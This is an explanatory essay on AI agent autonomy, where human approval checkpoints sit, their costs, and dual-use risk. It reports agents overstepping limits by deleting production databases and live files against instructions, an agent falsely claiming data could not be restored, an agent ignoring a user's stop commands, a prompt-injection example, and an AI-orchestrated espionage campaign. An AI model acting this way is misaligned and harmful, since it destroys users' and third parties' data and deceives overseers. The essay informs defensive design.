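# Dual-use autonomy in AI agents and the role of human checkpoints

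## How an AI agent acts, and where a person can stop it

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again until it reaches a goal that someone gave it. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to use or ignore, an agent can edit files, run programs, send messages and spend money. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) cites a coding agent that worked for 25 hours. An agent that can finish a tedious job unsupervised can also break into a computer system, or cause damage its owner never intended. A common response from companies and legislators is to keep a person available who can stop the agent. How well this works depends largely on where in the loop the person can intervene.

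### The loop, one action at a time

Suppose a company's server is running out of disk space, and a systems administrator gives an agent a single goal, to free at least 100 gigabytes while keeping the website up. The model can only produce text, so its first step is a tool call, which is a structured request for one action. In this case, the action is running a command that lists the largest folders. The harness, which is the software around the model, checks the request against any rules the company has set, runs the command on the server and returns the output to the model as text.

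The output shows 60 gigabytes of old logs, 15 gigabytes of leftover installer files, and 200 gigabytes in a folder named "backup_old". The model proposes deleting the logs, and the harness deletes them and reports the new free space. The model then proposes deleting the installers, and the harness deletes those too. This frees 75 gigabytes, which is short of the goal, so the model next proposes deleting "backup_old".

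Nobody wrote this sequence in advance. A conventional program mostly follows paths its programmers laid down. An agent, as Luo and Leon-Garcia describe it, proposes actions from a probabilistic space that shifts with the context, and some of the rare proposals at the edge of that space are unsafe. The folder may hold junk or the only copy of last year's customer records. Its name isn't enough to tell which, and the model may not look inside before it proposes the deletion.

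An AI agent can be controlled because the model only proposes actions, and ordinary software called the harness executes them. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes harnesses that cap the number of steps, the cost of each step, the running time, and the depth to which an agent may start further agents. Without such caps, an agent can loop indefinitely. A harness can also refuse certain calls or confine the agent to an isolated workspace. None of these controls requires a person, but a person is needed when the rules cannot determine whether an action, such as a deletion, is appropriate.

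### Dual-use, from export licences to agents

The same command can delete junk files or customer records, and the ability to navigate an unfamiliar server helps intruders as well as administrators. Such capabilities are usually called dual-use, a term from export control. During the Cold War, Western governments kept common lists of goods they would not freely ship to the Soviet bloc, including civilian technology with military value as well as arms. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), still uses the term in this sense. Its *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* defines a dual-use item as one with civil applications as well as military, terrorist or mass-destruction ones. An older version of the rule, *Dual use exports* (2001) in the Code of Federal Regulations, describes "dual use" as a "convenient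 term" for distinguishing these goods from the weapons that other departments license.

The meaning of "dual-use" has since widened from "civil and military" towards "beneficial and harmful", as Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens (2026) describe in *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation*. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) adopts the wider sense from the ethics of life-science research. The two senses conflict at points, and according to *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), there was no standard definition for AI at the time. For agents, the useful sense is the wider one, in which a capability is dual-use if it can serve both helpful and harmful ends, because the older definition would miss harm with no military purpose, such as a vandal wiping a server.

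Some of the export-control tradition applies well to AI agents. EUR-Lex's *dual use export controls* explains that an exporter applying for a licence in the European Union must name the end-user, the country of destination and the end-use. Unlisted goods still need a licence if the buyer intends them for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Licensing officers have thus long accepted that they can't decide a case by looking at the object alone. Assessing an agent also requires asking who set its goal, on whose machine, and with whose permission.

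Other parts of dual-use regulation carry over badly to AI. Export control starts from a list of things, such as lasers, sensors and navigation equipment. According to *Mind the Gap* (2024), AI systems contain no distinct component that a government could restrict without also impeding ordinary computing. This is slightly overstated, since the same paper notes that US controls cover certain chips used to train AI. But controlling chips affects who can build a model and does little to limit what a finished model does on a server. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) offered cryptography as a closer comparison because it is immaterial, runs on general-purpose hardware, has many legitimate uses, and protects as well as harms. Governments found cryptography hard to regulate through export rules.

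The larger gap, I would argue on the strength of the server example, is one of timing.

Some checks on an AI agent have to happen while it is running. A licence covers a shipment with a known buyer and a stated purpose, but an agent's actions take shape after delivery, one tool call at a time. For example, an administrator may be the rightful user of a server and have a lawful purpose, but the agent would still destroy records if it deleted "backup_old". No check on the customer could catch that deletion.

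### Five places to step in

A human checkpoint is a point at which the agent's work cannot continue or take effect until a person decides. On the server, the earliest possible checkpoint is plan approval, which happens before the run. The agent drafts a plan (measure the folders, delete logs, delete installers, remove old backups if necessary) and the administrator accepts, edits or rejects it. This requires one decision, and a careful administrator might strike out the last item. But the plan is written before anyone has seen what "backup_old" contains.

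Action approval comes later and closer to the harm. The harness holds a single tool call, shows the administrator the exact command, and waits for a yes or a no. This produces a stream of requests, most of them for routine actions such as listing a folder. How carefully people answer them is a separate question. Zhou and colleagues describe a common way to reduce the number of requests, in which the agent runs freely until a risk signal, such as sensitive data or an irreversible operation, triggers one.

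A checkpoint can also come after the agent does the work but before the work takes effect. The harness moves the files into a holding folder, and they are permanently deleted only when the administrator empties it. This suits deletions and draft documents, but it doesn't help once the agent has sent a password outside the organization in a web request.

The remaining two positions do not delay the agent. An administrator watching the run can interrupt it if she notices the deletion and acts before it finishes. Afterwards, she can audit the record of actions and undo what the system allows. If the folder held the only copy of the files, she can learn from the audit exactly when they were lost, but she cannot recover them.

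People often describe these arrangements as "in the loop" or "on the loop", terms familiar from the debate over autonomous weapons. In its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch sorted robots into those that deliver force only on a human command (in the loop), those that act under an operator who can override them (on the loop), and those that act with no human input (out of the loop). Baum and Laux draw the distinction more exactly in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026). A person in the loop is constitutive, meaning that the process produces no output without that person's contribution. A person on the loop is corrective, meaning that they stand outside the process but can prevent, change or override its output.

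If the administrator goes to lunch, an agent under action approval waits and the disk may fill up, while an agent she can only interrupt carries on and the folder is gone when she returns. The company's choice between the two depends partly on which failure it would rather have. Human Rights Watch counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because the supervision was so thin. The same warning applies here, because a stop button is a weak safeguard when nobody is watching.

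Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ranks in-the-loop control as the strongest and slowest form, and adds a person "over the loop", who sets objectives, reviews aggregate results and learns of individual harm late. Baum and Laux say that human oversight in the strict sense happens on the loop, because an overseer stands outside the process. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use "human in the loop" for almost any active part in a system's operation, including labelling data. When a vendor promises a human in the loop, buyers need to find out whether the system actually pauses for that person.

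### What an agent can do and what it may do

The same model could run under any of these arrangements. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its framework on this point, defining autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement and treating it as a decision separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a mediocre one can have high autonomy on a simple, well-bounded task.

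They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which depends in part on the tools available. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day unattended has low agency and high autonomy. For the server, this gives the company two separate controls. It can withhold the power to delete, or grant it and require a signature.

Scales of this kind are old. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the levels of Feng and colleagues, traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled work under the sea. Feng and colleagues name their five levels after the role left to the user. Applied to the disk job, they look roughly like this:

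| Level and user's role | The disk job | The user's means of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The administrator decides where to look; the agent suggests commands | Directs all the work; accepts or ignores each suggestion |
| 2. Collaborator | The agent clears logs while the administrator sorts the backups | Edits the plan; takes over any task at any time |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks which backups matter | Comments, pauses the run, requests changes; may have no way to take over |
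| 4. Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password or a sign-off | Allows or refuses at those points |
| 5. Observer | The agent decides everything, the backups included | Reads the activity log; has an emergency off-switch |

Between levels 3 and 4, the user loses the ability to approve plans. The agent still shows its plan but no longer asks for comments on it. At level 5, the user can interrupt the agent only in the bluntest way. Feng and colleagues see a case for level 5 when the agent works in a closed environment, or when the material is so complex that a user's intervention would make the result worse.

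To show that the level of autonomy is a free choice, they describe how one imagined agent would behave at each level, given the same model, the same tools and the same request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. They did not test this in an experiment, but existing products support it to some degree. Zhou and colleagues cite Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose permission modes range from fully autonomous execution to mandatory approval of every tool call.

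A single autonomy level doesn't always describe a whole agent, because a real harness can set autonomy tool by tool. The same run can be at level 5 for logs and level 4 for backups. Feng and colleagues also allow the "user" to be another AI agent, in which case an approver-level agent may run without any human checkpoint. They also note that a higher level doesn't always mean a higher risk. If a level 4 agent needs only one simple approval to do what a level 5 agent does alone, the risks of the two are similar.

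Their proposed test fits their definition less well. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then adds user involvement round by round until the agent passes a set success threshold, and assigns an autonomy level based on how much help it needed. A weak agent built to run unsupervised would fail the first round and receive a lower level than it has in practice. The test measures how much help an agent needs, but the company with the full disk also has to know how much freedom it has given its agent.

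### Who stands to gain or lose

The administrator is the user, the person who gives the agent its task. She saves an evening's work, but she will probably have to explain the missing folder. Her employer is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work. It gets a working server for less labour, and it decides which permissions the agent has and whether anyone has time to watch it. The provider supplies the model and earns money from its use. It may also benefit from people's interactions with the agent, which Mitchell and colleagues note can be used for further training. All three have some say over the arrangement.

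The customers whose records are in "backup_old" will never receive an approval request. As third parties, they gain a little if the website stays up but could lose a great deal. The harms that Mitchell and colleagues list, including leaked private data, unauthorised payments and exploited software flaws, can affect third parties as easily as the user. In an attack, the user gains while third parties bear all of the loss, so a checkpoint controlled by that user does not protect them.

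Even when the user is honest, oversight is unevenly divided. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers, deployers and users should share it, but find that nearly all of it now falls on users, who must pursue their own goal and monitor the agent at the same time. The administrator, for example, wants her 100 gigabytes and is also the only person the harness will prompt about the backups.

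## What a user gains and loses when an agent acts without asking

Every request the harness sends to the administrator has a price, because the agent does nothing until she answers. If a run contains W minutes of work and n approvals, and she takes w minutes on average to answer one, the run lasts

T = W + n × w

minutes in all. The wait w has two parts. Reading the command and deciding may take her 20 seconds. Noticing the request takes hardly any time if she is watching the screen, and an hour if she is in a meeting.

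### What the waiting costs

Suppose an agent needs 60 minutes to update a server's software and asks for approval 40 times. The administrator is doing other work and takes 90 seconds on average to answer each request. The waits add 40 × 1.5 minutes = 60 minutes, so the update takes two hours instead of one.

Parallel runs widen the gap. Four agents that never ask can update four servers in the same hour. If each agent asks 40 times, she gets 160 requests, which take her 53 minutes to read and decide at 20 seconds apiece. If the runs still last two hours, a request arrives every 45 seconds and she gets little else done. With twenty servers, she gets 800 requests and needs almost four and a half hours to decide them, so the updates take at least that long, however fast the agents work. Requests also start to queue, so w rises with the number of runs.

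Heavy users of coding agents work this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories that Anthropic published, describes how Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, keeps three or four Claude Code sessions open and checks in when he needs to. One agent he started at 10 p.m. worked until 5 a.m. and left him three sets of code changes to look at. His sessions run in "auto mode", in which a separate model screens each action in place of the user. According to Vorwerck, Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in this mode than under the previous default.

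Cutting interruptions ninefold does not multiply output by nine, because it reduces the number of approvals, n, but not the working time, W. In the single-server example, dividing 40 approvals by nine leaves four or five, and the run falls from 120 minutes to about 67. The formula also counts every approval only as a delay, although an administrator who rejects a mistaken step five minutes into the work may avoid wasting the remaining 55 minutes.

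### Measured gains

Users may spend less time waiting without finishing more work. Nearly all the evidence on how much they finish comes from programming, where researchers often count pull requests, the sets of code changes that developers propose to add to a shared project.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. This figure bears most directly on approvals, but it is also the weakest. Anthropic sells the product, and nobody assigned users to the mode at random, so some of the difference may come from the kind of developer who switches it on.

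*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average developer's monthly count had reached 44.3, which is 2.09 times the baseline of 21.2.

The 2.09 figure includes the effect of everything else that changed at the company over that time. To isolate the effect of the tools, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after first using AI, relative to colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate was 1.46 times. This estimate is also uncertain, because two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet started, put the average effect of adoption at about 14% and 18%, and neither result is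 statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They also regard the company as an unusually favourable site because it paid for unlimited use of AI tools.

The extra pull requests cost money and require attention from reviewers. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. The number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while software reviewers took over much of the checking. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is somewhat reassuring, but this measure leaves out faults that nobody has noticed yet.

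In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied how much of the added code reaches anyone. They matched more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with similar developers from the same week one year earlier, whom AI tools were less likely to have influenced. The simplest tools, which complete a line as the developer types, raised the number of commits (recorded sets of code changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%. Adding agents that work alone, the step closest to acting without asking, brought it to 180%. That last step raised commits by about a sixth, from 2.4 to 2.8 times the baseline.

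The gain shrinks at later stages. The same developers worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases, the versions meant for users. New apps became more common in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four.

Their explanation is that people remain the bottleneck in reviewing and releasing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. A simplified version of their model, with a single stage, gives a feel for the number. Let x be the amount of code and h the human effort spent on it, both equal to 1 at the start, and assume for illustration that they matter equally. Output is then

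Y = (½x⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling the code while h stays constant raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by 26%. An agent that never waits for its user speeds up the part of the work that is already fast, but the user still has to decide what to do with the results.

These studies are observational and cover software, by far the most advanced use of agents. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly. Both papers cite a 2025 experiment in which experienced open-source developers worked 19% slower with AI. Several generations of tools have appeared since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current agents, but it is a reason to be wary of any single multiplier. None of the larger studies separates the effect of removing approvals from the effect of having an agent at all.

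An extreme case shows what agents can do when human checkpoints are removed. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, and until 2026 it contained 535,496 lines of code in a language called Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using agents to translate it into Rust in 11 days, with about 64 of them working at the peak. The computing would have cost around $165,000 at list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model, and nobody had three engineers do the translation for comparison.

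A person approving each action could not have kept up with the agents. In the busiest hour they recorded 695 commits, and approving those at 20 seconds each would have taken almost four hours. Sumner instead spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model, and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. For most of the 11 days he read the agents' outputs and changed the process when something went wrong. Two other instances of the model reviewed each piece of code for faults, and the finished program had to pass the old program's test suite, which makes over a million checks. Sumner counts 19 known regressions (things that used to work and broke) and says his team has fixed them all.

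Two minutes into the main run, the agents began to interfere with each other's work. They shared a folder, and some used Git, the program that records versions of code, to set aside or discard unfinished work they found there. There was little work to lose so early in the run. Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid those commands and then resumed the run.

### How a run goes wrong

An agent can do exactly what its user wrote and still do damage. An instruction to free 100 gigabytes states the result the administrator wants but leaves out nearly everything she wants to keep. A colleague would infer what to keep from years of working in the same office, while the agent guesses from the text it has read. An agent can also misread a complete instruction. Anthropic describes an internal case in which an employee asked for read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to assign a role with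 full administrative control of the whole cloud account, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

Other accidents begin when the agent's first method fails and it chooses a substitute that goes beyond the task. In a second case from Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. This would have leaked the report, but the automated check again stopped the action before it took effect. Such persistence is much of what makes agents useful, since a tool that gave up at the first error would need constant supervision, but a user who approved the original plan has not approved the substitute.

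A false report does harm later, when the user relies on it. After a long run, most people read the agent's summary rather than the record of its actions, and the model generates that summary like any other text. If the agent reports that tests passed when they never ran, the user may build on broken work for weeks. To guard against this, Sumner manually checked that the tests were running and had not been skipped. An agent can also wrongly report that something is lost when the user could still save it.

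Long runs have a problem of their own. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and that one wrong step spoils the result. If errors strike independently, the chance of a flawless run of 100 steps is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will make at least one error in about 63% of 100-step runs. At 99.9% reliability per step, the chance of an error-free run rises to about 90%. Achieving the same 90% over 1,000 steps would require about 99.99% reliability per step.

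Agents read the results of their actions and often repair their own mistakes. If an agent gets 99% of steps right and fixes nine out of ten of its errors, its effective reliability is 99.9% per step, which is why capable agents can work for hours. But errors also tend to cluster. An early false belief, such as mistaking a live folder for a copy, can make every later step wrong in the same way, and an agent that checks its work against that belief won't notice the mistake.

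The calculation also shows the value of checking work along the way. Suppose a reviewer catches every error, and the agent must repeat any stretch of work that contains one. If she checks only at the end of the 100 steps, the agent will take an average of 273 steps to complete the work without errors. If she checks after every 20, the average is 122. This saving depends on the agent being able to repeat the faulty stretch, which it can't do if a step has deleted the only copy of the input.

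In all of these failures the agent was still working for its user. In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material the agent reads. A web page might contain, in white text on a white background, a line telling any AI agent to send its user's recent invoices to a certain address. The model receives both this line and the user's instructions as text, and nothing in the form of the words guarantees that it will follow only the user's. If it follows the planted line, the attacker can use all the access that the user granted the agent. Access to a mailbox and the web is enough to send the invoices.

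How often attacks on an agent succeed depends heavily on the model and its safeguards. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs wrote 72 attack scenarios and ran each ten times, using its own browser tools. An attack succeeded if the agent took an irreversible action against the user, such as leaking sensitive data or committing fraud. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attempts succeeded when the model had full access and 5.83% when a reviewing model was in place. Against Anthropic's latest models, an average of 0.09% succeeded without a reviewer, and none succeeded in auto mode. The ranking deserves some caution because Anthropic paid for the comparison and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. The size of the gap matters more to a user, who could not have known from the task whether an agent without a reviewer would fail about one time in five or one time in a thousand.

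### Three deletions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out an agent from Replit, which builds applications from plain-language requests. The AI Incident Database's *LLM-Driven Replit Agent Reportedly Executed Unauthorized Destructive Commands During Code Freeze* (2025) reproduces a press report that Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission. SFist (2025) quotes his standing rule to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". Fortune (2025) reports that the project was also under a freeze meant to prevent any change to live systems. The agent nonetheless ran commands that wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

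It could do so because an agent working in development, where programmers try things out, also had write access to the production database, the one in actual use. The time to stop it was just before the command ran. Lemkin had asked for a checkpoint at that point, but only through a written instruction to the model, and evidently nothing in the harness blocked the command.

The agent then told Lemkin that it could not restore the data, but he tried the rollback himself and it worked. The Stack noted that Replit's own introductory documentation described a rollback that covered database changes. If he had believed the agent, he would have lost the data permanently. He told Fortune that he now knows to challenge such claims. Replit's chief executive announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode.

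Much of the coverage focused on the agent's statement that it had "panicked" when its queries returned no results. That statement is poor evidence of what happened, because a language model asked to explain a disaster will generate a plausible explanation from the conversation so far, without any reliable record of why it chose the earlier command.

The second case includes a similar confession and a more instructive chain of permissions. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to run their bookings. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes how in April 2026 the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the live system. The agent found a login credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway,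 the company that hosted the data.

To do that, the agent needed an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for software. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but Railway offered no way to narrow a token's permissions, so this one could delete anything. The agent sent one request, and nine seconds later the production database was gone. The backups were deleted too, because Railway kept them in the same volume.

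Crane's project rules and Cursor's own instructions both warned against destructive actions that nobody had requested. He concludes that such text is only advice to a model, and that the companies running the underlying systems have to enforce the limit. This is hard to dispute, since both warnings failed. He does not say whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands. Even if it had asked, the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so a person approving it in a hurry could have mistaken it for staging, as the agent did. Railway could have asked for confirmation by name, but its API did not ask for any confirmation. Nobody could realistically have interrupted the agent in nine seconds.

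Most of the people harmed had never heard of the agent. Crane's customers were rental firms, and on Saturday morning they had no record of who was arriving to collect cars. He restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

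Crane wrote when the data still seemed lost and he was angry at two suppliers. On Railway's blog, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms that the agent used a token it found on the user's machine, and reports that Railway has since recovered the whole database. Tom's Hardware reports that people who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions requested through software, the route agents use, took effect at once. Railway now allows 48 hours for both.

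In the third case, the user recovered none of the lost files. The account rests on a 2026 Reddit post that its author has since deleted, so nobody can check the details. The user, whom the agent addressed as Craig, asked Claude Code to make 11 repairs to a collection of programs for analysing historical stock-option prices. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that he told it to copy the relevant files, work on the copies and leave the originals alone. Ten repairs went well. The last involved rebuilding a test copy of the project, which contained 614 junctions. Junctions look like ordinary folders in Windows but lead to another place on the disk, in this case the live files.

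According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, the agent wrote its own cleanup script because the existing script could not refresh the copy in place. The new script had safeguards against deleting linked folders, but they did not cover the folders nested inside. In 103 seconds it deleted 55,550 files, including 7,332 from the old copy and 48,218 live files. It also deleted Git's stored history, and the developer had no copy on another machine.

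The agent had permission to write to the live files, though its instructions were to leave them alone. A person could have stepped in when it abandoned the existing script for a new one, or read the new script before it ran. Reading it probably would not have helped, because the script appeared to protect linked folders, and spotting the gap took more care than most people give to a cleanup routine. The agent did report honestly, telling Craig to stop and read and that it had broken something, but by then only a copy elsewhere could have helped him.

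Users can't always stop an agent, even when they are watching it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, gave an assistant called OpenClaw access to her Gmail account after it had behaved well on a test account. According to *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*, an article on the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua, OpenClaw began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages despite her commands to stop.

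Nobody knows how common such accidents are. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents did harm without an attacker. RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian news summary of the research, adds that Cyera reviewed 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026. Of these, 344 concerned companies, and 137 involved real damage. In 65 cases, the damage came from deleted data. The agent almost always had access to a command line or a code repository and did not ask for confirmation of dangerous commands.

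Cyera sells products that guard against such incidents, and public reports are a poor sample because they cover failures such as a wiped database but rarely uneventful work. Without a count of harmless runs, the figures can't show how often agents cause harm. Cyera also estimates that requiring human confirmation of irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 incidents. That holds only if the person asked would have recognised the danger and refused, which the PocketOS command and the cleanup script both give reason to doubt.

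### Access, reversibility and the clarity of the task

In all three deletions, the agent had access that its task did not require. Lemkin's agent did not need to write to the live database, and Crane's did not need control over production storage to work in staging. With narrower access, the same wrong command would have produced an error message. The agent might then have looked for a workaround, as Crane's did when it searched for a token. Access limits therefore have to cover credentials left on the machine as well as those the user provides.

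The role of clarity is less straightforward, because all three users were clear about what they did not want. Lemkin demanded to see changes first, Crane's rules warned against destructive commands, and Craig put the originals off limits. A prohibition helps only if the agent recognises, when it acts, that the action is prohibited. Crane's agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and Craig's script treated live folders as part of a copy. Sumner had a test suite, which was better than a prohibition because it could distinguish good work from bad without relying on the agent's understanding or honesty. Vorwerck describes a similar choice at Nuro, whose overnight agents work on problems with a measurable score. "Tidy up the project" has no such test, so a user who delegates it finds out whether the agent understood her by checking what remains afterwards.

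Reversibility determines how much a mistake costs, and it was what separated Crane's recovered database from Craig's lost files. It also enters the choice between waiting and risk, which the earlier formula can help to make explicit. Let p be the chance that an unattended run contains a harmful action, L the hours its damage would cost, and c the catch rate, the share of harmful actions that the person approving would block. Approvals save more time than they cost when

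p × c × L > n × w.

In the server update, 40 approvals add an hour of waiting. If a wiped disk would take 500 hours to rebuild and the administrator catches every harmful command, approvals save time on average once the chance of such a command in a run exceeds 1 in 500. If she catches half, the threshold is 1 in 250. With a tested backup that restores the disk in two hours, even perfect attention would save time only if more than half of all runs went wrong, and no one would use an agent that failed that often.

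The inequality leaves out losses to other people, such as the drivers at the rental counter, so a user who counts only her own hours will require approval too rarely. It also uses the same wait for every action, though a user can change that. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he lets agents run for most work but goes back to checking each action by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. In the server example, if the harness requests approval only for deletions and a run contains two of them, the wait totals three minutes. If the disk has no backup and the administrator catches every bad command, those two requests are worth answering once the risk exceeds 1 in 10,000.

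## The same capability in attackers' and defenders' hands

When a criminal or a spy runs an agent, the person answering its approval requests wants it to do damage, and a checkpoint helps that person attack more accurately.

### A campaign with people at the gates

The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

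The group split the work between people and agents by phase. People picked the targets, and agents surveyed several of them at once and wrote up their findings. An operator then decided whether to break in. Inside a network, agents worked out how far they could get, but an operator authorised access to the most sensitive systems. Agents also sorted the stolen data by intelligence value before an operator chose what to take away.

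Between these decisions, nobody approved individual actions. At the peak, the agents carried out several operations a second, far too many for a person to follow. Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, the hands-on part of an intrusion. The operators were approvers on Feng and colleagues' five-level scale. They were also in the loop in Baum and Laux's strict sense, because the attack could not move to its next phase without them.

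The operators needed these pauses partly because the agents were unreliable. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have passwords that did not work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. People therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic regards as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Such false reports waste spies' time, and they also mislead honest users after long runs.

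### Hours of agent work, minutes of review

Anthropic gives timings for two parts of the campaign, when agents looked for a way into a target and when they extracted data from a database.

| Stretch of work | Agent's time | Operator's time | Ratio, short ends paired | Ratio, long ends paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a way in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 30 to 1 | 24 to 1 |
| Extracting data | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 24 to 1 | 18 to 1 |

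The agents worked roughly 18 to 30 hours for each hour of human attention, assuming that longer stretches of work took longer to review. Without that assumption, the ratio could range from 6 to 1 (the shortest work with the longest review) to 120 to 1 (the longest work with the shortest review).

The ratio limits how many runs one operator can supervise. Let A be the agent's time on a stretch of work and H the time a person needs to review it. If the agent waits during the review, one operator can keep

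N = (A + H) / H = 1 + A/H

runs going, which comes to between 19 and 31 here. An operator would reach that number only by reviewing without a break, with each new report arriving just as the last review ended. Anthropic's estimate for the whole campaign is less dramatic. It puts the human share at 10 to 20% of total effort, and if effort means time, one operator could manage 5 to 10 runs. The two timed examples probably leave out much of the work of choosing targets, setting up the system and checking doubtful claims.

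Even the lower figure is high compared with ordinary action approval. In the server update described earlier, the administrator spent over 13 minutes per hour of agent work answering 40 requests at 20 seconds each, a ratio of about 4.5 to 1. She could raise the ratio by approving only at the end of each phase, but her own data would be at risk in between. GTG-1002 could accept that risk more easily because most of the damage would fall on other people's systems.

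Outside researchers doubted how autonomous the campaign was. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that some thought Anthropic had exaggerated the agents' role and played down the human one. DigitPatrox's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* quotes security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let other investigators look for the same intruder. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attackers' methods, has an entry on the campaign, but the entry closely follows Anthropic's account and cites a single source for each method.

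The objections cast more doubt on the percentages than on the division of labour. Anthropic inferred the agents' share from the volume and speed of requests, and it could see only what passed through Claude. An operator who checked results on another machine would have left little trace in that record, so Anthropic may well have underestimated the human share.

### More attackers, fewer pauses

Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It finds that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. People still set the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

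A French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations linked to European politics and broke into at least 14. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. In a third operation, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, a person was more involved and chose each target individually.

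Some later operations have run without human checkpoints that were present in the 2025 campaign. In that campaign, GTG-1002's operators decided when to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, whereas one financially motivated actor in the 2026 report ran agents that did both without supervision. In another operation, 13 agents gathered publicly available material on a schedule with no person involved. But more autonomy did not always mean more harm, since Anthropic reports that a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. Autonomy makes attacks cheaper and more numerous, but the damage from each one depends on what the attacker gains access to.

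The 2026 report addresses some of the earlier criticism. It includes indicators of compromise for several cases, and Microsoft had separately described one of the Russian group's methods in July. But Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they cannot be used to estimate what share of attacks now work this way.

Evidence from outside Anthropic supports this. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Google's threat analysts saw, for the first time, attackers finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, without a person involved. They based this on an exposed server whose owner had labelled the system a pilot, so it suggests where practice is heading but is weak evidence of how common such automation is. The analysts also found that such systems currently gain speed but lose stealth, leaving traces that make them easier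 to catch.

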